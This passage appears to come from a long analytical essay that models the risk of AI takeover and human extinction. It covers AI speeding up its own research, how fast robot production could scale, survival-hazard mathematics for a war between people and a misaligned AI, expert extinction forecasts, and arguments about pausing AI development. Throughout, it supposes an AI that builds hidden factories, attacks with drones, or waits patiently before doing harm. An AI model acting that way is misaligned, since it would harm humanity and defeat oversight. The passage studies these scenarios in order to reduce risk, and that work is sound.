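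AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

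If AI is doubling the pace of AI research, the constant growth rates in the example are too simple. A six-month lead would then contain as much progress as a year did before. Only Anthropic can use the unreleased models behind the speed-up. Everyone else has to prepare with older systems, so the rest of the world already lags behind the most advanced AI, even without a conflict.

None of these figures measures the power to attack or defend. A model that can complete research tasks that are twice as long isn't twice as likely to win a war. The same model can also find bugs for attackers or fix them for defenders.

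### How fast robots could multiply

An AI can copy its software in minutes, but factories take longer to build. Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how much longer in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots would then replace the workers, and with existing technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines might replicate in days or weeks. This last estimate is by far the most speculative, since it relies partly on comparisons with living things.

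Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure by a different method. He used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today there are too few workers to staff many extra factories, but if robots did all the work, the economy could use nearly everything it made to build more mines, power stations, factories and robots. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

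The start would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary machines exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. The real rate could be higher, because he assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, or lower, because he also assumes that nobody is bombing the factories.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 16 million drones in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precision gears for their joints, and the world makes enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

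They then imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting any particularly hard limits. For these estimates, they assume that human engineers and managers run everything, and they don't account for robots building robots.

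If that is roughly right, an AI could have an enormous number of drones years before it had enough robots to replace human workers. During those years it could do terrible damage while still needing people to keep its computers running. Ten million robots working day and night would put in as many hours as about 42 million people on a 40-hour week, which is within the range of Cotra's guess about the size of the workforce behind today's AI. But most of those jobs need different skills from those of the first factory robots.

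### A human economy at war

All of these growth rates assume peace. A war would destroy human factories and power stations, and probably some of the AI's.

Countries under attack can still increase weapons production for a while. Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 30 percent in 2022, but Denain and Rivière report that production of its small attack drones, which began in artisan workshops, grew to more than 2 million a year. By its own government's index, Germany's arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 despite Allied bombing. Production collapsed in the last months of the war, after bombing had wrecked the railways and fuel plants.

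Both countries did this largely by giving up other things, such as civilian goods, and a country can only give those up once. Ukraine also had rich allies whose factories were out of range. In the Second World War, the growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, according to Denain and Rivière, but American factories were safe from bombers. Even there, building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years. After a worldwide attack, there might be no country safe enough to expand production as America did.

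The example with two growth rates can include this damage. People again start eight times stronger than the AI, and all the rates are invented.

| AI's power each year | People's power each year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Grows by 41 percent (doubles in two years) | The AI catches up after 6 years |
| Doubles | Shrinks by 20 percent | The AI catches up after about 2.3 years |
| Grows by 10 percent | Shrinks by 20 percent | The AI catches up after about 6.5 years |
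| Shrinks by 40 percent | Shrinks by 20 percent | People's lead grows by a third each year |

In the second row, people could stop the AI from gaining on them only by destroying 60 percent of its power each year, after that power had doubled, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. That would be very hard if the AI had its own factories in places people couldn't find or reach.

The third and fourth rows are more like a war that starts early, while the AI still depends on human power stations and chip factories. Damage to the human economy then also slows the AI. A fight that weakens both sides could last for years and still favour people, if they can go without electricity and new chips for longer than the AI can. If the AI instead has an independent economy that doubles every year, even a truce favours it, because people would have to rebuild faster than that to keep their lead.

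## How the length of a contest enters the probability of extinction

A war between people and an AI could last for years if each side kept damaging the other, or if the last survivors hid well. The danger of extinction would change during that time. It might rise because the AI finished its own power stations, or fall because people learned to protect their food and water. Describing such a war requires a slightly more general formula than the one for a constant hazard. The rates in the examples below are invented, because nobody has data on a war like this.

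### Adding up the hazard

Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard of extinction at time *t*. A hazard is a rate and not a probability, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) explains, so it can be greater than 1. A hazard of 2 a year means roughly a 0.5 percent chance of extinction on each day that people are still alive, and an 86 percent chance over a year.

In a very short interval Δ*t*, humanity survives with probability 1 − *h*(*t*)Δ*t*. To survive a longer period it has to get through every interval in turn, so the chances multiply. For a small number *x*, 1 − *x* is almost exactly e^(−*x*), and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The chance of surviving until time *T* is therefore e^(−*H*(*T*)), where *H*(*T*) is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the hazard from the start of the contest until *T*. The cumulative risk is

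*P*(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*H*(*T*))

If the hazard is 0.1 a year in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 0.2 in the third, *H* is 0.6 and the cumulative risk is 45 percent.

Hazards from several sources also add up. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) considers 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, through either collapse or extinction. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting 231 years. Adding one more biologist, or an equally dangerous AI, would shorten that by only 28 days.

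Sotos also considers an AI with a 5 percent chance per year of ending civilisation, which is about as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the 231 years to about 13. He still ranks superintelligence as a secondary concern, because he thinks 50,000 people with the means to end civilisation are a more likely and earlier danger. In a contest, hunger, disease and other countries' nuclear weapons would all add to the hazard from the AI.

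A hazard can't be negative, so *H* never falls as time passes, and neither does *P*. Extinction by the tenth year is at least as likely as extinction by the fifth, because it includes every case in which humanity was already extinct by the fifth. But this compares one contest at two dates, and a short contest with a high hazard can still be more likely to end in extinction than a long one with a low hazard.

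### Constant, rising and falling hazards

The chance of having survived can only go down with time, but the hazard behind it can take many shapes, as *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) points out. The risk of death rises steeply with age in humans but stays nearly constant in naked mole rats, according to *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018). Only a constant hazard is *memoryless*, a property that *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes. Under a constant hazard, humanity's chance of surviving the next year would be the same after ten years as it was at the start.

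The table gives the cumulative risk for a contest with a constant hazard, one with a falling hazard and one with a rising hazard.

| Hazard of extinction | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.2 a year | 18% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| Starts at 0.2 a year and decays at a rate of 0.5 a year | 15% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Starts at 0.02 a year and doubles every two years | 2% | 24% | 83% | Almost 100% |

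In the second row, the hazard at time *t* is 0.2 × e^(−0.5*t*), so it shrinks by about 39 percent each year. However long the contest lasts, the hazard adds up to at most

0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

and the cumulative risk never exceeds 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. Prolonging this contest from ten years to a thousand would add only about 0.2 percentage points. In the third row, the first year is much safer than in the other two, but a truce that merely extended the war from five years to ten would more than triple the risk.

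The cumulative risk of extinction can approach 100 percent even if the hazard keeps falling. If the hazard were 0.2/(1 + *t*), it would halve in the first year and keep falling, but *H* would be 0.2 × ln(1 + *T*), which has no upper limit. The cumulative risk would be 38 percent after ten years, 60 percent after a hundred and 75 percent after a thousand. To limit the long-run risk, people would have to reduce the hazard faster than that.

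When the hazard changes over time, the safer of two plans can also depend on how long the contest lasts. *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* (2008) applies the constant-hazard formula to endangered species. If conditions stay the same, a plan that gives a species a better chance of surviving 20 years also gives it a better chance of surviving 200. This needn't hold for a war in which conditions change. A constant hazard of 0.05 a year is safer than the table's decaying hazard over two years, with a risk of 10 percent against 22, but much more dangerous over 20 years, with a risk of 63 percent against 33. The two risks are equal just before the end of the eighth year, so a government that expected a short war might choose a plan that would be a mistake in a long one.

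Some of the risk may also come all at once. If an opening strike has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, people run that risk whether the contest then lasts a month or a century. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a *step risk*, and calls a risk that builds up over time a *state risk*.) Suppose that if the strike fails, the hazard is 0.01 a year for ten years while the AI builds factories, and 0.3 a year once the factories start to spread over the planet. Counting the strike, the cumulative risk is 28 percent after ten years and 84 percent after fifteen. During the first ten years, people could easily think the danger had passed.

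### When people can also win

A war can end because people win, and the hazard from that war then stops. Let *h* be the rate of extinction and *w* the rate of human victory, and suppose that both are constant. The chance that the contest is still going at time *t* is e^(−(*h*+*w*)*t*). The chance that extinction happens in a short interval Δ*t* around that time is *h*Δ*t* multiplied by that number. Adding up all the intervals gives the probability that the contest ends in extinction:

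*h* / (*h* + *w*)

The contest lasts 1/(*h* + *w*) years on average.

| Situation | *h* per year | *w* per year | Chance of extinction | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 5 years |
| People become harder to kill | 0.02 | 0.10 | 17% | 8.3 years |
| People become worse at fighting back | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% | 8.3 years |
| Both sides slow down by half | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 10 years |
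| The AI becomes deadlier | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | 2 years |
| People hide and mostly stop fighting | 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% | 16.7 years |
| People counterattack at great risk to themselves | 0.30 | 0.60 | 33% | 1.1 years |

Whether a longer contest makes extinction more likely depends on what lengthens it. In the second and third rows, better shelters and a failed resistance would both lengthen the average contest from 5 years to 8.3. Better shelters would cut the risk to a third of its original value, while a failed resistance would raise it to 83 percent.

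With constant rates, only the ratio of *h* to *w* affects the final result. A truce that halved both rates would double the average length of the war and leave the risk at 50 percent. In the sixth row, hiding halves the yearly hazard but cuts the rate of victory by nine tenths, so people live longer on average but are more likely to die out in the end. A government might accept the dangerous counterattack in the last row because it triples the hazard but multiplies the rate of victory by six.

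The chance of extinction within the first *T* years is

*h*/(*h* + *w*) × (1 − e^(−(*h*+*w*)*T*))

In the starting example, the probability of extinction is 43 percent after ten years and never goes above 50 percent. Ignoring the possibility of victory would give 63 percent after ten years and near-certainty after fifty, because that calculation assumes that every war continues until everyone is dead.

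If both rates stay constant, the length of a war is also unrelated to who wins it. In the starting example, half of the wars that end in the first month end in extinction, and so do half of those that end in the thirtieth year. Length and outcome are linked only when comparing wars with different rates. Shorter wars will tend to be more likely to end in extinction if the wars differ mainly in how deadly the AI is, while longer wars will if they differ mainly in how well people can fight back.

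The rates might also change during a single war. If the AI still ran on human power stations at first, people would have their best chance at the start. Suppose that *h* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.10 for the first five years, and that once the AI is independent, *h* rises to 0.10 and *w* drops to 0.01. At the outset, the war has a 61 percent chance of ending in extinction. If it is still going after five years, that chance is 91 percent. Delay is dangerous in this case because it uses up the years when people are most likely to win.

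If the order is reversed, so that people start out nearly helpless and organise an effective defence after five years, the overall risk is almost the same, at 58 percent. But if humanity is still holding out after five years, the remaining risk is only 33 percent, so it would make sense to try to gain time.

### Adding a settlement

A settlement gives the war a third way to end, even if distrust makes one hard to reach. If the two sides settle at a rate *s*, the probability that the war ends directly in extinction becomes

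*h* / (*h* + *w* + *s*)

With *h* and *w* at 0.10 and *s* at 0.05, the probability of extinction is 40 percent, and the average war lasts four years instead of five. People win in another 40 percent of cases and settle in the remaining 20 percent.

The settlement might fail, though, or might really be a surrender to an AI that kills everyone later. Let *q* be the chance that a settlement eventually leads to extinction. The total risk is then

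(*h* + *q* × *s*) / (*h* + *w* + *s*)

If *q* is 0.5, the total risk is back at 50 percent, and the settlement has only postponed some of the deaths. In general, a settlement lowers the risk of extinction only if *q* is less than *h*/(*h* + *w*), the risk if the fighting continues.

Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover has about a 25 percent chance of leading to extinction. Using that figure as *q* for a surrender would lower the total probability of extinction from 50 to 45 percent. But people's chance of winning, and so of staying in control of their future, would also fall, from 50 to 40 percent. Someone who thinks permanent disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction might therefore prefer to keep fighting.

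The last person can also die long after a war is lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a population's loss of the ability to reproduce from extinction itself. If a war left only people who could no longer have children, *q* would be close to 1 even though they might live for decades in peace.

### Why a long war can seem to get safer

The average hazard can fall during a war even if neither side changes. Suppose people don't know whether their opponent is weak, with a hazard of 0.02 a year, or overwhelming, with a hazard of 2 a year, and both are equally likely. The average hazard at the start is then 1.01 a year.

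After three years, people have survived in 94 percent (e^(−0.06)) of the cases with a weak opponent, but in only 0.25 percent (e^(−6)) of the cases with an overwhelming one. People who are still alive then are therefore almost certainly facing a weak opponent.

| Years survived | Chance that the opponent is overwhelming | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.26 |
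| 2 | 1.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.025 |

The average hazard has fallen by a factor of 40, although a weak opponent and an overwhelming one are each as dangerous as before. The survivors would be right to feel safer, because holding out for three years is evidence that their opponent was weak from the start, even though it did not make the opponent any weaker.

Engineers have seen the same effect in machines. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, examined the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet airliners. In the pooled data, the systems seemed to fail less often the longer they had been running. But within each aircraft, the failure rate was constant, though higher in some aircraft than in others. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, shows that the overall rate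 falls because sturdier systems make up a growing share of those still running.

The average hazard can fall even while every opponent is getting stronger. If both hazards in the example grew by 20 percent a year, each type of AI would be 73 percent more dangerous after three years, yet the average would still fall from 1.01 to about 0.036. A falling average therefore doesn't prove that people's defences are working.

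Survival could also reassure people too much if a strong AI might choose to wait. Suppose three opponents are equally likely, and the third is as powerful as the overwhelming one but does no harm for the first five years. After three years, people can almost rule out an overwhelming AI that attacks at once, but there is a 51 percent chance that they are facing the patient one, which will start doing harm in two years.

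### What dated forecasts imply

Some researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by a certain date. If the chance is *P* over the next *T* years, the average hazard is

−ln(1 − *P*) / *T*

In the most recent survey, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest answers, 60 to 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.

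In September 2026, several prominent researchers gave personal estimates after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, mentioned a 10 percent chance, potentially within a decade. These researchers chose to speak publicly, so their estimates don't show what a typical researcher thinks.

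Older surveys covered more people and found much lower risks. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One version of their question asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years, and the median answer was 5 percent. Hadshar reports that 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting events) took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as nearly 3 percent, which was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 percent.

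| Forecast | Event | Chance | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chalmers professors | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 60–80% before 2050 | 4–7% |
| Williams, if nobody slows AI down | Extinction | 70% within 3 years | 40% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | More than 10% within 10 years | More than 1% |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% within 100 years | 0.05% |
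| Tournament experts in 2022, median | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |

The highest hazard in the table is about a thousand times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different events and assume different conditions, but a gap this large must mostly reflect disagreement about AI itself.

A hazard can also change over time without the average showing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows some of this, because in May and June 2026 its panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by three different dates. The catastrophe was defined as killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which is far short of extinction. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 0.08, 1 and 2 percent.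 If each deadline is the end of the year, these forecasts imply the following hazards.

| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.2% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.2% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | 0.1% a year |

In both cases, the hazard falls by half or more after 2050. The experts may expect people to get better at controlling AI, but the fall could also come from the same selection effect as in the example with two opponents. A forecaster who isn't sure whether advanced AI is dangerous would expect a dangerous one to do its damage early, so a world that reached 2050 unharmed would probably have the safer kind. The median at each date may come from a different expert, so these hazards are only a rough guide to what any one expert believes.

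Many of the best-known estimates have no date, so nobody can convert them into a yearly risk. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. A 10 percent chance works out to about 1 percent a year if it is spread over a decade and about 0.02 percent a year if it is spread over 500 years.

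Adding a deadline to the question doesn't always change the answers as much as it should. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5 percent both for the undated question and for the version with a limit of a hundred years. Researchers may think that nearly all of the danger falls within the next century, or they may have picked a small round number without thinking much about the date. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the risk for all time must be at least as high as the risk within a hundred years, so the dated question can still serve as a check on the undated one.

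The forecast dates depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast reached 50 percent at 17 years among researchers asked to give a year for each of several probabilities, and at 34 years among those asked to give a probability for each of several years. If forecasts of extinction are equally sensitive, a change of wording alone could double or halve the estimated hazard.

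The yearly risk also depends on when the danger is assumed to begin. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics. It set the risk at zero until scientists can make a pathogen that could kill everyone, and constant from then on. After that point, the yearly risk was 0.023 percent based on the experts' forecasts and 0.00016 percent based on the superforecasters'. Doing the same with AI would concentrate the risk in the years after a dangerous system exists. For instance, if the experts' 3 percent risk all fell between 2050 and 2100, the yearly risk would be 0.06 percent in that period instead of 0.04 percent from the start.

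The forecasts behind these hazards include futures with no contest, so none of the hazards is the *h* of an actual contest. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade could mean a 20 percent chance of a contest that has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, or a 10 percent chance of a contest that nobody would survive. The average hazard is about 1 percent a year in both cases. But if the contest in the first case lasted three months, the hazard during it would be about 2.8 a year, more than 250 times the average.

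## Whether slower AI development lowers the total risk

The main argument for slowing AI development is that people might learn to control AI before anyone builds a superintelligence, and so never have to fight a misaligned one. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed ways for the government to control how fast American AI companies progress, and in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that slower progress could add a year or two for safety work. But the development period may be dangerous too, and extending it leaves more time for something to go wrong.

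### State risk and step risk

Whether slowing down helps depends partly on whether the danger is a state risk or a step risk, in the terms of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A family living beside a volcano runs a state risk for as long as it stays there. Someone crossing a minefield runs a step risk, and at half the speed still treads on the same ground. (Toby Ord calls step risk *transition risk*, as Damon Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post from 2021.)

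AI development may involve both state risk and step risk. A powerful model could turn against its developers on any day it is in use, which is a state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. Slower development therefore adds to the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. If they do, they have a good reason to go slowly.

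As an illustration, suppose that development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that half of the hazard comes from each kind of risk. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, so each kind contributes about 0.69. If development takes twice as long and nobody learns anything, the state hazard doubles:

2 × 0.69 + 0.69 ≈ 2.08

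The chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent. If people use the time to learn enough to cut the hazard to a quarter throughout, the total hazard falls to 0.52 and the chance of catastrophe to about 41 percent. They need to cut the hazard by a third to offset the extra exposure.

The result also depends on how much of the hazard is state hazard.

| Source of the hazard | Half the time, no learning | Full speed | Twice the time, no learning | Twice the time, hazard cut fourfold |
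|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from steps | 75% | 75% | 75% | 29% |
| Half from each | 65% | 75% | 87.5% | 41% |
| All from states | 50% | 75% | 94% | 50% |

If there is no learning, faster AI development never increases the risk in this table. The case for slowing down depends almost entirely on what people would do with the extra time.

### Gan's model of a leading company

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much safety research could achieve in a fairly detailed scenario. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months if AI development proceeds at full speed.

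A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among three uses. At full speed, 50 percent goes to research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Capability is an index that runs from 0 to 1, and it rises at a speed of

research productivity × √(computing power used for capability research)

Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. Productivity also rises tenfold over the period, because more capable AI is better at AI research. With eight times the computing power by the end, research goes 10 × √8, or about 28, times as fast as at the start. The second half of the capability range takes only about three months.

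Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against the current model and all later ones. The hazard per month is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard of running a model at the current capability, and *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Both grow as AI becomes more capable. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. At the usual 5 percent share, one month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the company moved all its computing power into safety research, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

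Over the 18 months, the hazard adds up to ln 4, which means a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control over AI. The monthly hazard rises from about 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end, and three quarters of the total falls in roughly the last three months.

### Learning first, then repeating the same path

Gan examines a policy of pausing at the beginning, because the early models are much less dangerous than the late ones. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. At the end of that year it has four times as much computing power, so it can do the original research at the original speed with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50. It uses the rest for safety research and finishes a year late.

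Under this policy, the chance of losing control is about 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and 8 percent even if it is only 69 percent as productive. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. A regulator who was confident that research would be as productive as assumed could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which reduces that loss to 4.1 percent and leaves an 8 percent risk of losing control.

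The 69 percent comes from a test of two promises a regulator might want to make: that the total hazard will stay below about 4.9 percent a month, and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so the company needs to halve it 5.8 times. Even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes about 17 months. If research were half as productive, the task would take 34 months, but the company has only 30. No policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 57 percent, though learning first can keep them at 69 percent.

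A monthly limit on risk is much weaker protection than it sounds. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of disaster. The policy does better because its monthly risk stays far below the limit for most of that time.

If safety research produces nothing, slowing AI development can raise the total risk. Holding capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would stretch development to 30 months and raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. Making the company do its research with much older models would raise it to about 92 percent. But a year's pause at the start would lower the risk to about 70 percent, because the company would return with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit would shrink or reverse if such rapid progress were itself dangerous.

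The least certain number in the model is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan chose it so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the reduction the AI Futures Project had guessed strict safety rules would bring. The 75 percent and the 18 months are also that group's judgments. The 8 percent therefore follows from those guesses and Gan's other assumptions, and no experiment supports it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, which would be false if later systems were harder to control.

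All of these figures are probabilities of losing control. On Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, the policy would cut the chance of extinction from about 19 to 2 percent. If nearly every takeover would kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be almost the same as the chance of losing control. The calculation leaves out any physical defences that people might build during the extra year.

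### Why faster growth might be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for technology as a whole. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster growth lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through ten levels, each with a hazard of 2 percent a year. The cumulative risk is 18 percent if it spends one year at each level and 33 percent if it spends two. If it stops at any level for good, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear stand-offs again.

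Their argument works only if technology eventually becomes very safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. They think it may fall because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard might therefore rise while a society is fairly poor and decline once it can afford strong precautions.

Growth has a less clear effect on step risk. If each new technology requires an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never running them avoids it. If running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth adds risk. In a passage from a later version of the paper, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that in that case there may be a safest rate of growth, which is above zero as long as any state risk exists.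 They write in that version's abstract that the safest rate "may easily be high".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner differ from Gan mainly over how people become safer. In their simplest model, people become safer only by reaching the next level of technology, whereas in Gan's model they can keep learning while capability stands still. A pause is useful if safety researchers can learn a lot from today's AI, but if they can learn only from more advanced systems, most of the pause adds exposure to risk.

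Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth in technology is disastrous. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², because safety improves with time regardless of technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 2, and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard has no limit and the chance is zero. Their main result also assumes that every technology speeds up together, so it does not cover a government that slows the most advanced AI while continuing to fund vaccines and safety research.

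### Counting the people who die while waiting

Delay also has a cost that has nothing to do with extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, and a friendly superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and most diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much AI risk would be worth accepting for the sake of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

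(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. When he allows that AI could become safer over time, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

How long to wait depends heavily on which losses are counted. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, that safety research cuts this risk by 5 percent of its current value each year, and that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing extinction. Someone who only wanted to avoid extinction would wait about 33 years, until the launch risk fell to 2 percent. After that, each year of waiting would add more risk than it removed. Binder's model balances the same two dangers.

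Someone who followed Bostrom's approach would also count each person's chance of dying while waiting, which is about 2.5 percent a year if people have 40 years left. Waiting the first year would lower the launch risk by only half a percentage point, so they would launch immediately. The two would choose launch dates 33 years apart even though they agree about AI.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore doesn't address how to minimise the risk of extinction. He says in the forum version that he had planned to cover this but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion worried that people would cite the calculation in favour of acceleration and forget what it left out. A reply there defended considering only existing people as one part of a more complex moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician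 Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

In many cases, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress quickly once researchers can study the real system, and then to slow down as they use up the easier ideas.

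In Gan's main scenario, safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons never go out of date, so the best time to pause is at the start. If productivity instead triples and half of what people learn early becomes useless by the end, the best time to start a year-long pause is the ninth month. Waiting until then makes little difference, leaving a risk of 27 percent compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately. The scenario starts with AI that can already automate software engineering, so even an early pause would come fairly late in the history of AI.

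### Companies that race

A company might want to slow down but fear losing to its competitors. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), compares three racing companies with three that follow a common rule. The racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the rule that is best for the companies as a group, they finish in 69 months, with a 4.1 percent risk.

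The companies in the model race because each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first. Without that prize, they would slow down. Each company values the future less than the present, by 0.25 percent a month, and counts only its own third of the shared hazard, so it would accept another month of delay if that cut the total hazard by more than 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would cut it by 0.083, eleven times as much. Gan set the strength of the commercial motive to reproduce the assumed speed, so the model shows how competition could cause a race but doesn't measure how strong that effect is.

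One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its competitors slow down only partly. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would still leave a 54 percent risk. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the race, because no company could get ahead. But real companies would publish late or keep some secrets, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

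### The less careful rival

A rule that applies to all developers in one country doesn't bind developers in another. If careful developers slow down, a less careful rival might build superintelligence first, which might raise the total risk.

How strong this objection is depends on how much worse the rival would be. As an illustration, suppose that the leader's AI would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed and 10 percent if the leader slowed down, while the rival's would have a 70 percent chance. Assume also that only the first to finish matters, and that the leader always wins at full speed. If slowing down gives the rival a chance *p* of finishing first, the total risk is

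0.10 × (1 − *p*) + 0.70 × *p*

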